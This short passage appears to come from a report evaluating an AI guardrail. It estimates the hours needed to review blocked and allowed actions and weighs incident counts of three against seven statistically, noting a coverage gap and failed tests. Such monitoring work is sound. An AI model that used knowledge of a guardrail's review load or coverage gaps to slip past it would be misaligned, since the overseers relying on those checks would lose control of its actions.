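At three minutes per block and one minute per allowed action, the two large reviews would take about 53 hours a quarter. Writing new tests would take extra time, but one person could probably do all of this work part-time.

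The company can act on the coverage gap and the failed tests immediately, but it needs more time to draw conclusions from the incident counts. The split of three incidents against seven favors the guardrail, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the guardrail did nothing. The weighted figures point the other way because of a single moderate incident. If the trial continued for three more quarters with the same results each quarter, the totals would be 12 incidents against 28, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.
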